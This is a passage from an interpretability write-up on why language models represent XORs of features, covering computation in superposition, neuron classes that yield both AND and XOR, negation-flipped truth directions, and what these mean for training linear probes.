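The third possibility is that the model computes unneeded XORs because computing many combinations is useful, even if most go unused. Early layers run before it is settled which combinations later layers will need, so the model may compute many and use only a few, much as a reservoir does. If so, training that penalizes activity should remove the unused XORs. Shah expected both accidental and useful XORs to become rarer or weaker as they combine more features, as in the last row of the table above.

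*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers a way to test where such features come from. It trains small transformers, then repeats the training with the same random seed and data order, measuring direct, pre-cached and shared influences on a feature at each step. Pre-caching means computing something now that helps to predict later words. The method could help to show whether the XOR of "Alice" and "not" arises by accident or because it helps to predict later words.

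### Many ANDs from few neurons

Marks also worried that a model lacks the capacity to represent every XOR. N features have about 2ᴺ possible XORs, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 features, and storing each along its own direction seems impossible. But as the first section showed, a linear readout can compute the XOR of a and b from a, b and their AND, so for pairs of features the question becomes how a model could represent many ANDs.

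Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. It works when few features are on at once, so that they seldom interfere. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from storing features to computing with them. Its main task, Universal-AND, is to compute the AND of every pair of m inputs, of which at most s are on. The obvious solution uses one ReLU neuron per pair, or 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs.

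In their construction, each neuron instead receives a small random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron is on when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To find the AND of inputs 1 and 2, a readout averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Suppose there are ten such neurons, and one of them also receives input 7. If inputs 1 and 7 are on and input 2 is off, that neuron is on by mistake, but the average is only 0.1. With suitable subsets, the number of neurons needed grows much more slowly than the number of pairs.

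Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights represents all these ANDs without training. The readout for each AND adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. When both inputs are on, two weights of the same sign change a neuron's total more than two weights that partly cancel, and after the ReLU this leaves a signal for the AND. The errors shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the layer's width.

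They suggest that this could explain Marks's XORs and warn that a probe may find features that a network never uses. Marks's shuffled model is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that randomness alone is enough to produce the XORs. But the theorem concerns a single layer that receives the features directly, whereas the shuffled model had to carry them from earlier words through many layers.

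Hänni and colleagues' work also shows why probe accuracy is a weak test of whether a model uses a feature. A probe needs only a boundary between the two classes, however narrow the gap. They define a stricter form of representation, in which a readout must give nearly 0 or nearly 1 for every input. Later layers can combine features represented in this way, but Hänni and colleagues proved that those layers may be unable to combine features that are merely separable. Measuring how close the readout of Marks's XORs comes to 0 and 1 would show whether later layers could compute with them.

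*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also addresses the capacity worry, by showing that one layer can store exponentially many features, relative to its number of neurons, in a form that the next layer can easily read. This again requires few features to be on at once, but many XORs are on even when few inputs are. If 3 of 100 inputs are on, only 3 of the 4,950 pairwise ANDs are on, compared with 291 of the XORs. Getting XORs from stored ANDs avoids this problem.

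### Four kinds of neuron that give both AND and XOR

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on Universal-AND. The standard setup had 100 inputs with 3 on at a time, 1,000 ReLU neurons and a linear readout for every pair of inputs. In the trained networks, each neuron received every input, unlike in the sparse construction. Each input had one of two weights, typically 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, assigned in no discernible pattern.

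For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Class A has a weight of 0.1 from both, and class C has −0.25 from both. Class B1 has 0.1 from v₁ and −0.25 from v₂, and class B2 has the reverse. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, the neurons' outputs and two readouts are:

| v₁ | v₂ | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
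| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first readout is AND and the second is XOR, although the network learned only AND. Class A neurons stay above zero for all four patterns, so they only add up their inputs, and the XOR readout does not use them. The interaction between v₁ and v₂ comes from the other three classes, whose outputs ReLU sets to zero for some patterns. The four classes respond differently enough that any function of v₁ and v₂ can be written as a weighted sum of their outputs.

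The XOR readout needs larger weights than the readout for v₁ alone. The weights for v₁ are 4 for A, −4 for B2, 8/3 for B1 and −8/3 for C. The XOR readout uses 20/3 for B1 and B2 and −40/3 for C, the smallest class, which has about one neuron in sixteen. If each class's weight is spread evenly over its neurons, the XOR readout's weight vector is about 3.5 times as long as the one for v₁ in Euclidean norm. Allowing a constant term in both readouts reduces this ratio to about 2.5. A longer weight vector also amplifies the noise from other inputs.

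Training usually penalizes large weights, so Newgas concludes that a probe will tend to favor v₁ over the XOR. The preference may reverse for some proportions of the two weights if the penalty is on the weights' absolute size. The simplest probe for v₁ trained only on patterns with v₂ = 0 weights each neuron by the difference between its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 0). With the outputs in the table, and scaled to give 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 0), this probe gives 0.48 for (0, 1) and 1.35 for (1, 1). A threshold of ½ therefore classifies all four patterns correctly, though only just for (0, 1). So a probe can still work when the XOR is readable, but the XOR can remove most of its margin for error.

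Newgas also found a similar pattern of readout weights after freezing the first layer at random values, which agrees with the theorem on random layers. The comparison to a language model is limited because the inputs entered separately rather than in superposition, and because the circuit did not form when many inputs were on at once. With 100 inputs, when 10 or more were on, the networks often learned a readout close to 0.4(v₁ + v₂), which has no interaction term.

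### The truth direction that flips with negation

Unlike the XOR of "Alice" and "not", the XOR of truth and negation is useful to a model, because it is true exactly when the claim without "not" is true. For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true and contains "not", so the XOR is false, as is the claim "Paris is in Australia". A model probably has to compute whether the claim without "not" is true before it can apply the negation.

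Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found this direction in several language models, including LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B. They approximated the activity for each statement as

average for the topic + τ · t_G + τp · t_P

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G is a general truth direction. The direction t_P carries the product τp. Moving along it leads toward the true statements among the affirmative ones, but toward the false statements among the negated ones. On topics left out of the fitting, t_G classified both kinds of statement well, while t_P was right on nearly all affirmative statements and wrong on nearly all negated ones.

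This explains why earlier truth probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. In affirmative statements p is always 1, so a probe learns roughly t_G + t_P. If the two directions are perpendicular and the noise is equal in all directions, the probe's output for a negated statement is proportional to τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²). The probe transfers if t_G is longer, performs at chance if they are equal, and gives reversed answers if t_P is longer.

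Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three conditions in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe at each layer on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated statements. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means it ranked every false statement above every true one.

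| Layers | Share of truth-related variance along t_G | Along t_P | Probe trained on affirmative statements, tested on negated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (shares at layer 7) | about 0.1 | about 0.38 | score near 0 in layers 4 to 10 |
| Layer 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | in transition |
| Middle | larger | shrinking | transfers well |

Bürger and colleagues found their pair of directions in layer 12 of a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair reflects a stage of processing rather than a fixed property of truth. The early probe classifies affirmative statements almost perfectly, so testing it only on those would not reveal the problem. The order of the layers also fits the idea that the model first matches the city with the country and then applies the negation.

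Model size may also matter. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any score above 0.5 as success, a low bar. They also probed only one layer of each model, so part of the difference may come from how far the computation had progressed at that layer. In a control with random weights, probes for truth scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

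### What this means for people who use probes

The usual advice for training a probe is to avoid features that correlate with the target. If a model represents XORs, a feature that never varies in the training data can also mislead the probe, so the data should include both values of any feature likely to change later. Bürger and colleagues trained their lie detector on affirmative and negated statements together, and it was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more realistic lies. Nobody can vary every feature, but the strength of an XOR direction indicates which ones matter most.

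XORs of simple word features can also make a probe look more capable than it is. Suppose a movie review is followed by a label of "positive" or "negative". The label is usually correct when the review contains "great" and the label is "positive", or when neither is true. A probe could therefore classify many labels as correct or incorrect from the negated XOR of these two features, even in a model that does not represent truth. Marks suspected that this was why contrast-consistent search had worked on small models.

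Intervening on a direction gives better evidence that a model uses it than decoding it does. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) intervened on a negation direction in Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, adding this direction, which was derived from English sentences, introduced negation at least 85.6% of the time, and removing it eliminated negation at least 88.0% of the time. The same intervention along the direction for "Alice XOR not" would test whether anything in the model depends on that XOR.

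Probes still perform poorly on unfamiliar data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models perform poorly on long texts and conversations of several turns. XORs are only one possible cause, since long inputs can also change the features themselves. Researchers could test whether a probe can read the XOR of the target feature and "the text is long", and whether removing the XOR's direction before training makes the target feature's probe transfer better.
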